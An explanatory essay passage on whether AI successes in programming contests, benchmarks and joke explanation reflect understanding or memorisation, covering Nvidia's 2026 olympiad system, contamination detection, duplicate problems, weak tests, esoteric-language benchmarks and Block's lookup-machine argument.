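AtCoder has since restricted ordinary contestants' use of generative AI in its short heuristic contests, starting on 29 August 2026, and plans separate divisions for people with and without AI in the long ones, according to its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026).

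### Nvidia's system at the 2026 olympiad

In August 2026 a system built by Nvidia became the first to outscore every human contestant on an International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problem set. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600, where the gold threshold was 361.12. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also given in Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

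The team ran the system during the contest in Tashkent, before the problems became public. The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the students and could make up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. It had no internet access but could run code locally, and it used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors at once. The run was unofficial, and the olympiad did not supervise it.

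Nvidia's search method, GenCorrect, works in five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The software discards those that don't compile, groups the rest by similarity, and submits ten from different groups. The judge returns a score for each subtask. In the next round the model receives the best scores so far and three earlier programs. The software picks these programs so that they preserve the points already won, fill the gaps and keep some variety.

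Ficek and colleagues measured what each part contributed by testing a small model on the 2025 olympiad problems, which they had excluded from the data they used for further training. The gold threshold that year was 438.3.

| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one program per problem | 130 |
| After training on worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| After one round of search, 10 submissions per problem | 361 |
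| After five rounds, 50 submissions per problem | 468 |

Training added 161 points and search another 177, but search would have achieved much less without the training. The original model scored 272 when it wrote 200 programs per problem and the team counted its best result on every subtask, with no limit on submissions. The trained model scored more than that with a single program per problem, and 461 under the same rule as the original model.

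The judge's feedback probably helped a lot too. The first round of search, which uses no feedback, added about 70 points, and the four later rounds added about 107. But the later rounds also involved 40 more submissions and up to 800 more programs per problem, so feedback may not account for the whole gain.

The system that competed live used a much larger model, with 550 billion weights. The team relied on search enough to accept a less accurate model in exchange for speed. They stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which cut its score with one program per problem from about 356 to 317 on the 2025 olympiad but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. They also had it write 1,000 programs instead of 200 in the last round, for a total of up to 1,800 per problem.

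For the last round, the model wrote test inputs and a scoring script, which the software used to choose the ten final submissions. This may not have made much difference. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard five-round version five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score was well within the normal range. At least one of the five runs scored just below the best human, but all five beat the gold threshold by more than 130 points.

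### What practice and search leave open

A model in a live contest can't have memorized solutions to the problems, but it may have practiced on similar ones. Nvidia collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from programming websites. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1.2 million worked solutions, about 55 per problem, to train the small model. Nearly all of the small model's gain from training came from these solutions, so it acquired its skill largely by imitating a stronger model.

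No human contestant could work through all 22,000 problems in Nvidia's collection, but it is harder to tell how closely the 2026 olympiad problems resembled them. Experts could search the collection for the problems most similar to each olympiad problem. If the main idea were already there, the live score would be weaker evidence of generalisation. But Nvidia cannot release the full collection because it doesn't have the right to redistribute all of it.

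Search raises a different difficulty. Suppose that each program a model writes has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,800 programs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1800} \approx 0.83$$

A system could therefore usually produce a correct program for a problem that its model almost never solves. We would hardly say that a student understood a problem if only one in a thousand of their answers was right. But to score, the system also has to find the correct program within 50 submissions. A system that reliably does so must have some way to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, which is evidence of some grasp of the problem. OpenAI's 11 correct first submissions at the ICPC are stronger evidence of this than a success on the fiftieth attempt.

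A model without search can look much weaker. In October 2026, Alarifi and Alam gave GPT-5.5 three olympiad problems from 2022, 2024 and 2025 (*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, 2026). The model wrote one program per run and got no feedback. Over 81 runs per problem, it averaged about 67, 31 and 25 points out of 100. It beat the average contestant on only one problem and scored below the average gold medallist on all three.

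The comparison is uneven because the students had hours to work and up to 50 submissions, while the researchers limited GPT-5.5 to medium reasoning effort. Three problems are also too few to represent the whole olympiad. The older problems, at least, had probably been public long before GPT-5.5's training ended, yet the model did poorly on one of them, so having a solution on the web does not guarantee that a model can reproduce it.

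### Undisclosed computation and unsupervised runs

When OpenAI and Google announced their 2025 results, they did not say how many programs their systems wrote or how much computation they used. Competitive programmers asked about both in the Codeforces discussion. One also objected to a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and suspected that the team had better conditions than Google's.

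Nvidia gave a figure of 760 processors. Running them all for the full ten hours would come to 7,600 processor-hours, while each student had one computer. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe their result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources. The imbalance matters a great deal for whether the contest was fair, but less for whether the model relied on memorisation, because extra processors cannot recover a solution that the model never saw.

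Most of what we know about how the systems ran comes from the companies that built them. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but Google notes that this review did not cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. Outsiders therefore have to take the developers' word that nobody helped a system during the contest.

A company can also enter a contest quietly and announce the result only if it is good, which would make published results look better than typical ones. This was harder to do at the 2026 AtCoder finals. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder announced the match as part of the contest and offered 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the machine and finished first, so a defeat would also have been public.

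## Why a test free of leaked problems is hard to guarantee

Live contests keep leaked answers out, but there are only a few each year, and each has only a handful of problems. For most published scores, outsiders have to work out afterwards whether the model had trained on the test. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for doing this on reasoning models they had deliberately contaminated, so they knew which questions each model had seen. The best methods worked fairly well at first, but ordinary further training made them less effective, and contamination at the very end of training left almost no trace.

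### How detectors look for leaked problems

The simplest detectors search for text that the test and the training data share. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Such a search requires access to the training data and misses most reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several filters of this kind on the near copies of Codeforces problems they had found in Olmo 3's data. The best filter removed 6.5% of the copies, and all the filters together removed 10.9%.

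Other detectors use the probability that a model gives to each token, because a memorised text should contain few improbable tokens. A model trained on many copies of the O'Riley joke will probably predict "money" after "Does that mean I can keep the". The Loss detector averages over all the tokens in a text, while Min-K% uses only the least probable ones. But a text may also be predictable because it is conventional, so LiRA compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model.

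A third approach is to reword a question and see whether the model becomes less confident or less accurate. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on reworded versions of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o rewrote the questions to describe key people or things without naming them, and the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points for both Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 but did not fall for GPT-4o. Some of the average drop may be unrelated to memory, since the models also had to work out who or what each question described.

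Different detection methods can also produce very different results for the same questions. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them because the search results contained much of the wording and the correct answer. They then hid either a word in the question or one of the wrong answers and asked six models to fill it in. This way, they flagged 72.5% of the same questions, averaged over the models.

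The higher figure is not a believable estimate of memorisation, because Reddy M and Karmakar compare the models with a guesser who picks words at random, and context often reveals the missing word. If the question were "Which gas do plants absorb during ____?", anyone who had studied biology could write "photosynthesis" without having seen the question before. The web search has a different weakness, since a question can be online without having entered a model's training data.

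### Models contaminated on purpose

Wang and colleagues took six collections of mathematics and science questions and put half of each into the training data, with worked solutions by a stronger reasoning model. They kept the other half out. They measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a random question from the first half than to one from the second. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

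In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason using worked solutions, including solutions to leaked questions. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after the same training without the leaked questions. The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning on other questions, as a developer normally would.

In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason and trained them further on only the leaked questions. The score of a model with 14 billion weights rose from 59.8% to 69.2%, and the score of one with 8 billion rose from 48.4% to 60.1%.

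The table shows how well six of the ten detectors did. The last column is an average over the four models.

| Detector | Early contamination | After reinforcement learning | Contamination at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA (reference model) | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.4 |
| Loss (all tokens) | 75.5 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Min-K% (least probable tokens) | 75.0 | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| Max-K% (most probable tokens) | 69.8 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
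| CDD (similarity of repeated answers) | 55.8 | 55.3 | 52.0 |
| Neighbor (reworded text) | 50.7 | 50.4 | 49.5 |

Five of the ten detectors, including the last two in the table, were about as accurate as guessing even before the reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that they were designed for the text a model trained on. Outsiders do not have the worked solutions that developers use, so Wang and colleagues had to apply the detectors to the models' own answers.

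Reinforcement learning hid the contamination without removing its benefit. The contaminated model still averaged 45.6% afterwards, 5 points more than a model trained in the same two stages without the leaked questions. In a longer run on 10,000 questions, the detection methods Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% all fell to about the level of guessing. More training on clean worked solutions did not have this effect, so the model was not simply forgetting the leaked questions.

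Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much any one update can change a model. Without clipping, Loss dropped by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. They argue that a model's correct answers to questions it hasn't trained on include more unusual ones, and that clipping reduces the influence of those answers. Training then makes the model more confident on the unseen questions until they look much like the leaked ones. A developer who uses a standard method could therefore hide contamination unintentionally.

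Contamination at the end was also hard to detect because the models' confidence rose by about the same amount on both halves of each collection, so the detectors had little difference to measure. Olmo's accuracy had risen just as evenly when Spiesberger and colleagues trained it on half of MuSR.

The detectors in this experiment had to tell apart two halves of the same test, but an outsider mostly wants to know whether the whole test score is inflated. Comparing that score with the model's score on a newer test of the same skill might still reveal inflation. Wang and colleagues also used no programming problems and no model with more than 14 billion weights, so the exact figures may not carry over to contest scores or to the largest models.

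A verbatim match in published training data shows that the model's developers had the item in their data, but not that it raised the model's score. A detector based on probabilities can give some evidence that a model trained on a large set of questions, but with an accuracy of 60% or even 80%, it can't establish whether the model trained on a particular problem. Finding no sign of a leak shows very little, because none of the ten methods could reliably detect training that had raised one model's score by almost 12 points.

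### What a problem's date cannot rule out

A newly published problem may duplicate an older one, so leaks are possible even when every test problem is newer than the model's training data, though detectors matter less in that case. In December 2024, the Codeforces user truth (2024), in *Problem:992C is exact copy of a pre-existing problem*, reported that one program had been accepted both for a problem in a contest just held and for a much lower-numbered problem already on the site. The user first blamed the contest's author, then acknowledged that the match might be an unlikely coincidence. A model that had memorised a solution to the older problem could have submitted it unchanged, and checking the newer problem's date would not have revealed this.

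Deliberate copying seems to be rare on Codeforces, and the site punishes it. dario2994, who coordinated Codeforces Round 810, announced that one of its two authors had copied a problem, and the first division's results did not count towards ratings. But dario2994 added that known problems sometimes appear by accident, and that this has happened to everyone who has organised many contests. MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, argues that ratings should never be cancelled over such accidents, since remembering many old problems is "not a bad skill". That policy is sensible for people, but it leaves reused problems in the record, where researchers who collect problems by date will pick them up.

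Even experts can miss the resemblance between a new problem and an old one. *A notorious coincidence (1854E)* (tfg, 2023) describes a problem from a summer 2023 contest that was almost the same as one set two years earlier. The person who wrote the older problem had tested the new contest and neither recognised the problem nor managed to solve it.

For *CPRet* (2025), Deng, Meng and colleagues searched contest discussions for complaints of this kind and had experienced programmers check them, which gave about 700 pairs of duplicate problems. In an exact match, a program accepted for one problem passes the other unchanged. In a near match, the program needs edits that someone unfamiliar with the second problem could make. In a method match, the main idea is the same but the code differs. The true number of pairs must be higher, because the search could find only duplicates that somebody had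 noticed and written about. A Codeforces user who worked on the project, cold chair, says duplicates have become noticeably more common and offers problem setters a free search tool to find them.

Deng and colleagues also used their search model to compare LiveCodeBench problems published after September 2024 with older ones. The more closely a new problem resembled an older one, the more often language models solved it, whatever its difficulty, and the smaller the differences between the models. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models relied on memorised patterns. Another possible explanation is that a familiar type of problem is easier for any solver who has learned the method, which would count as generalisation. Either way, many problems in a new set can test very little beyond what is already in the training data.

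The training cutoff may be wrong too. Jain and colleagues use the release date as a fallback, which is cautious unless the company later updates the model without changing its name. A published cutoff may also cover only the first stage of training, and the worked solutions and reinforcement learning problems used later may be more recent.

A small amount of material seen late in training can raise a score. Spiesberger and colleagues prepared 10,000 training examples that included four near copies of each of 125 puzzles from MuSR. They chose that rate to match the one they had found for easy programming exercises in Olmo 3's data. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 puzzles than the same models trained without the copies. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the version trained without the copies got worse during training.

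A cutoff gives no protection if the model can search the web during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. A search may return links that name the benchmark, the source article someone used to write the question, or a page with both the question and its answer. Pages with both are easy to find for past contest problems, because organisers usually publish solutions.

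Finally, a developer can inflate a score without training on any of the test problems. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each with an even chance of solving any problem in a test of 100. By luck, some versions will solve more than 50 problems and some fewer. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59 on average. The company can release this version and truthfully report its score of 59, but the model will probably score about 50 on the next test. This can happen with any problems that are public before the company picks a version, even if they appeared after the training data's cutoff date.

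### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Weak hidden tests can also make scores too high, even when no answers have leaked. In one HumanEval exercise, a program must decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) reprints the exercise with three tests, one of which requires the program to return "true" for the list 1.0, 3.9, 4.0 and a threshold of 0.3.

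A program that compares each number only with the next one in the list passes all three of these tests but is still wrong. For the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 with the same threshold, it returns "false" because it never compares the first number with the last.

Weak tests can greatly inflate a model's score. AlphaCode's developers found that 46% of the accepted programs in their own collection were faulty. If the same share applied to a model that scored 40%, it would really have solved about 22% of the problems.

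Weak tests, which accept some incorrect programs, inflate scores on both old and new problems, so comparing the two scores can't reveal the fault. They may also distort comparisons between models, because weak tests help a model that often writes nearly correct programs more than one whose programs are usually either right or far off.

### Private, renewed, generated and rewritten tests

One remedy is to keep the problems secret. *MathArena* (2025), whose own questions come from recent mathematics competitions, gives FrontierMath as an example of a private collection. But outsiders cannot check secret problems for errors, weak marking or resemblance to older problems. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the problems to the company's servers, and their secrecy then depends on what the company does with them.

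*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) makes an easier compromise by using problems that are public but hard to find. Its 83 problems come from regional university contests and from examinations at the National University of Singapore, and none are hosted on the major contest sites. They come with their official tests, which also addresses the risk of weak tests. But some of the problem statements may have been online as documents. The collection is also small, so if a model solves half the problems, its score has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 percentage points either way.

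Continually renewing the problems, as LiveCodeBench does, keeps them open to inspection but requires a steady supply of new ones. Chen and colleagues point out that people write contest problems by hand, and that new problems may differ in difficulty from the old ones. Each batch is also useful only until models with later training cutoffs appear.

A computer can produce new problems much faster than people can. For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote generators for 44 kinds of task, including arithmetic, number sequences, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. They estimate that each generator can produce more than $10^{15}$ different problems, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it gets. Software also works out every correct answer to each problem, which makes marking more reliable than with a handful of hidden tests.

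However, many of those problems differ only on the surface. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The generator varies the number of discs, the starting position and the letters that name the pegs. A version with only the letters changed counts as a new problem, but its solution is the same. Srivastava and colleagues accept that they guard only against recall of exact problems, and regard learning the general method as real learning.

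The generators for these 44 tasks are public, so a developer could produce a million practice problems and train on them. The resulting score would show that the model could do these tasks, and perhaps little more. Before writing a generator, someone also has to know how to solve that type of problem or check its answers. Generated problems are therefore a poor substitute for contest problems, which are often hard because the solver must find the method.

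DyCodeEval rewrites existing exercises. A language model suggests a setting, such as banking or healthcare, then gives each input a meaning in that setting and rewrites the statement to match. A separate prompt has a model check whether the new version still has the same solution. One original exercise is to write a program that splits a string into words at commas or spaces. In the rewritten version, the programmer has to extract keywords from social media posts for a recommendation system.

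To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained small Llama models on leaked exercises. After training, the smallest model solved 82% of the original exercises within three attempts, up from 22%. When each attempt used a different rewritten version of the exercise, its score fell from 17% to 13%. This is strong evidence that the model had memorized answers to particular problem statements and could not use them on rewritten versions.

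The results for models the researchers had not contaminated are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 72% of the original exercises within three attempts and 64% of the rewritten ones. Memorisation, the rewriting, or both may explain the gap. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 5% of the rewritten exercises did not match the originals. If that rate held throughout, faulty versions alone could lower the score from 72% to about 68%. Chen and colleagues also found that some versions contained so much extra detail that they might confuse the reader.

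Errors became more common when the researchers used a cheaper model to write the new versions. The share that matched the original fell from 95% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which rewrites recent contest problems in a similar way, uses a stricter check that requires programs that solved the original problem to pass the tests for the new version.

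Even a perfect rewrite of a problem is a near copy of the original. It prevents a model from succeeding just by recognising the wording, but the model can still recall the method. A large reasoning model is probably much better than a small Llama at applying an old method to a new story.

### Jokes have no release date

Leaks are harder to rule out for jokes than for contest problems, because jokes rarely have a known date of origin. Nobody appears to have counted the near copies of test jokes in a model's training data.

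The three grades of duplicate that Deng and colleagues use for contest problems can also apply to jokes. In a near match, O'Riley might become a banker accused of fraud, and a stored explanation would need only a new name and a new crime. In a method match, a woman cleared of stealing a car might ask the judge where she should park it now. The story and wording are different, but again the question makes sense only if the speaker is guilty. A model that has learned to explain the O'Riley joke has learned most of what it needs to explain this one.

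By this standard, few new jokes are entirely new, as PaLM's developers acknowledged about the ones they wrote. A topical joke offers some protection because it can't be older than the event it mentions. This version of the Stan Lee joke can't predate the news of Lee's death, but somebody could have made the same joke earlier about another person known for Marvel films.

The remedies for programming tests also work less well for jokes. A test-maker can write jokes and keep them private, but can't be sure that nobody has told them before. A web search like the one Cocchieri and colleagues ran on their new puns will miss a joke already told in other words. Changing the names and setting, as DyCodeEval does with exercises, mostly repeats what people already do when they retell a joke. Software can generate puns from a dictionary, but it can't verify that the result is funny the way a solver can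 verify a Sudoku.

Lenient marking inflates scores in the same way as weak hidden tests, which pass faulty programs. Jentzsch and Kersting, for example, accepted ChatGPT's incomplete explanation of the tomato joke. A stricter marker would have corrected that score even though the joke was old. Altered puns avoid more of these problems, because they remain useful tests however many times the original joke appeared in the training data.

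## Familiar problems in rare programming languages

A remembered Python solution might still work on a rewritten contest problem, but it fails when the problem asks for a program in a language that hardly anyone uses, even though the method is the same. Altering a pun similarly makes a remembered explanation wrong.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tests models on familiar problems in five esoteric languages, which people invent as experiments or jokes and seldom use for real work. Sharma and Chopra argue that a model that understands an algorithm should be able to express it in a new notation once it has read the rules.

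### Five odd languages

Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. In Befunge-98, the commands sit on a grid, and the computer can move through them in four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. A Shakespeare program is written as a play, and telling a character "You are a big big cat" gives that character the value 4.

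This is a complete Brainfuck program:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The first comma reads a character and puts its code number in the first cell. The `>` moves to the second cell, where the next comma reads another character. The commands in square brackets move left, add 1, move right and subtract 1, repeating until the second cell reaches zero. This adds the second number to the first. Then `<` moves back to the first cell, and the full stop prints the character with that code.

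The program doesn't solve "Sum Two Integers", one of the benchmark's easiest problems, though it looks like a solution. Given the input "5 7", it reads the character 5 (code 53) and the space (code 32), adds the two codes, and prints character 85, the letter U. The task takes one short line in Python, but in this language a correct program has to skip the space, convert characters to numbers and back, and handle minus signs. It also has to spread large numbers over several cells, because a cell can't hold more than 255.

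### The scores in March

The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. One easy problem is to count the vowels in a line, a medium one is to compute a factorial, a hard one is to count the primes up to N, and an extra-hard one is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program must pass all six tests to count as a solution.

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 with five prompting methods. In the simplest, the model read the language's documentation and wrote one program. Another method added three solved examples. In the other three, the model could correct its program up to five times after seeing how it had run. In one of these the model worked alone, in another it received criticism from a second model, and in the third the work was split into separate steps for planning, coding and criticism.

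The table shows the percentage of problems the best model solved in each language and the number of GitHub repositories tagged with that language.

| Language | Repositories | One attempt | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 | 100 |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
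| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

No model solved a problem above the easy level in an esoteric language. The solved examples hardly helped. The best result across all five languages was 17 programs out of 400.

There is reason to doubt the exact scores. In a May revision, which added the Python and JavaScript results, Sharma and Chopra attribute the scores to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, yet the main tables are identical to the March ones. Three newer models are very unlikely to have matched their predecessors' results exactly, so it is unclear which models produced them. The revision also presents the short program above as a model's attempt in a real run and gives its output for "5 7" as character 60, which that program could not have printed. Even many small errors would not erase a gap of almost 90 points, but differences of a few points between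 models mean little here.

### Scarce code or difficult languages

On the project page for *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra concluded that code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". They argue that a problem needs the same algorithm in every language, that all five languages can express any computation, and that the prompt included the rules, so the only thing that changed was how much code in the language the model had seen. On this view, a model that succeeds must be reasoning, because nobody has a commercial reason to train models on Brainfuck.

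But these languages are also hard to write in by design, so familiarity was not the only thing that changed. The scores do not follow the amount of available code either. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98, yet the models did worse in it. Whitespace also has more repositories than Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem in it.

Some programmers replied that they would score no better themselves. Sharma and Chopra have no human scores for comparison. One of them wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation the models received, which shows that a person can do it. But that person could run and fix each program, as programmers normally do.

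People also find it hard to use a method they understand in a notation they don't know well. Someone who can multiply 48 by 37 on paper would struggle to do it with XLVIII and XXXVII. Most people would convert the numbers to ordinary digits, multiply, and convert the answer back. Their slowness wouldn't show that they had only memorised multiplication.

There is better evidence that familiarity matters when the new language resembles a known one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 study, included Pyth, a very terse language based on Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in that study's prompts raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than in the five languages they tested themselves. The models could presumably reuse what they knew about Python, which is still a kind of transfer, though a less demanding one.

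A cleaner test would use an invented language that was new to the model but ordinary in structure. The May revision accepts much of this, stating that a firm causal claim would require deliberately varying the amount of training on an artificial language of matched complexity.

### Tokens and single attempts

Another objection is that models process text as tokens, which suit ordinary code better than strings of punctuation or blank characters. In March, Sharma and Chopra conceded that this could explain part of the failure in Whitespace, since software often strips or merges blank characters. By May they had checked this explanation and rejected it. Current models have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks, and they could copy a correct Whitespace program when given one. They failed because they kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told not to.

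The revision lists the three solved examples that the models were given for Whitespace, and all three are among the 80 test problems. A model could have scored 3 out of 80 by copying them, yet every model scored zero. If the list is right, something other than ignorance of the language must have kept correct programs from reaching the interpreter, the software that runs them, and the zeros are very poor evidence about reasoning.

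The objection that nobody programs in a single attempt applies more to the first two methods than to the others. Extra attempts without feedback helped little. Eight tries per problem raised the best score in Befunge-98 from 5.0% to 8.8%. Five rounds of correction didn't help much either, although the models saw the expected output for every test. If those results are right, a few chances to fix their mistakes were not enough for the models of the time.

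In March, Sharma and Chopra also tried two coding agents, which are language models equipped with software to edit files and run commands. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the problems in Brainfuck and 8.8% in Befunge-98. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 12.5% and 8.8%. Even with an interpreter, the gap was very large.

### Newer models with room to work

Three months later, it had nearly vanished for the best agent. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same 80 problems in every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times and submit up to three per problem to the hidden tests, which returned only the number passed.

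The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in each language. The last column shows Vals AI's scores for the same models on LiveCodeBench, for comparison with ordinary Python.

| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
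| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 41.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 83.9 |

GPT-5.4 failed only one of 320 problems. Two further sessions gave almost the same results for every agent. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came out before the benchmark, so they almost certainly were not trained on its published tests.

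Whitespace went from impossible to the easiest of the four languages. An agent can write a short Python program that outputs the required spaces, tabs and line breaks instead of producing them directly. Brainfuck, which has by far the most public code, was the hardest or joint hardest language for every agent except Kimi. If scarce training data were the main difficulty, one would expect Brainfuck to be the easiest.

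It is hard to say how much of the improvement since March came from better models. Opus 4.5 had solved 12.5% of the Brainfuck problems in Claude Code, and Opus 4.6 solved 80% in the same software. But the agents now had unlimited runs and were told not to give up on a problem before using all three submissions. When Sharma and colleagues allowed only three runs and one submission per problem, every agent's score fell, though the ranking stayed the same.

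### Writing Brainfuck with Python

The two strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. For "Sum Two Integers", Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck. The generated program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. The Python code kept track of which memory cell held which digit, and Opus reused that code on later problems.

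Sharma and colleagues then made the agents write the Brainfuck themselves instead of generating it with a program in another language. Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Part of the drop may come from losing other tools, because the ban on generators also took away the agents' command line. When the agents could generate the Brainfuck with JavaScript or Rust, they kept most or all of the advantage they had with Python.

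These results are the best answer to the original argument. GPT-5.4 had the same problems and Brainfuck rules in both conditions, and evidently knew the algorithms, but it failed 50 more problems when it had to keep track of the memory cells itself. A model that knows how to solve a problem can therefore still score low when it writes the language directly, because it isn't fluent in the notation.

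An agent that writes Python to generate a Brainfuck program gives good evidence of understanding, in the sense that requires a solver to cope when the form of a problem changes, at least on short, standard problems. The agent does rely on a familiar language, and the idea need not have been new to it, because people had already published Brainfuck generators. But the generated program has to follow Brainfuck's rules exactly, and the agent has to work out how to build addition, comparison and printing from eight commands. A stored Python solution to the problem would not supply any of this.

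A written description of the strategy was not enough for the weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 5 to 8. When the researchers also supplied Python helper code, with no solutions to the test problems, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Those two could evidently solve most of the problems once they had the basic tools. Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7, so it lacked more than the tools.

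### How much of the gap remains

By June 2026, GPT-5.4 had closed the gap between Python and these four esoteric languages when it could run and correct its programs, averaging 99.7% in the four. The gap was still wide for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini came within three points of GPT-5.4 on LiveCodeBench but averaged 32.5% in the esoteric languages, so its LiveCodeBench score was a poor guide to how well it would handle an unfamiliar language. The contrast is even larger for Kimi K2.5, but the study's settings list an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, so the scores being compared may come from two different models.

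Neither the June results nor the May revision's doubtful figures for GPT-5.4 establish how well a newer model would do in a single attempt without an interpreter. The agents also did not attempt Unlambda. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026, and later to use less-known or newly created languages. A new language would be the more useful addition, because no model could have been trained on code in it, and its designers could make it easy enough that a failure would be hard to attribute to the notation.

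## Whether success on a new problem shows understanding

A language model that explains a truly new joke, or writes a correct program in a live contest, cannot be repeating a stored answer, but it is less clear whether it understands anything. Philosophers were arguing about whether machines can understand long before language models existed. Some of their arguments depend on whether the problem was new, and others would apply to any computer program, regardless of what it solved.

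### How much a single success counts

A success favours understanding only so far as it is likelier under understanding than under memorisation. Bayes' rule expresses this as a multiplication of odds:

$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{success})}{P(M \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(U)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid U)}{P(\text{success} \mid M)}$$

In the table, U means the solver understands this kind of joke or problem, so its answers stay correct when the details change, and M means it relies on memorised answers. The probabilities are made up, and U and M start out equally likely.

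| Result | Chance if it understands | Chance if it has memorised | Ratio | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a famous joke | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Solves an unseen contest problem | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| Fails an unseen contest problem | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 30% |
| Accepts a ruined pun | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

Explaining the famous joke is very weak evidence of understanding, because a model that had only stored an explanation would do nearly as well as one that understood the joke. Solving the contest problem is much stronger evidence, even though a model that understands is less likely to solve it than to explain the joke.

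The 5% estimate of a memoriser's chance of success is the most open to dispute. If the training data contained an older problem with the same solution, a memoriser might succeed 40% of the time. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the probability of understanding would rise only to 60%. When a system writes 1,800 programs and submits the best, both success probabilities have to describe the whole system, including how it chooses which program to submit.

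Multiplying the ratios for several successes is valid only if each success is independent evidence. A solver that has memorised the explanation of one famous joke has probably memorised the others, so explaining ten famous jokes is little more evidence of understanding than explaining one. Multiplying the ratios for all ten would raise the probability of understanding to about 76%, which is too high.

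### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of memorisation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Programmers pick out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible and store them in a machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further reply, it does the same, matching the whole conversation so far.

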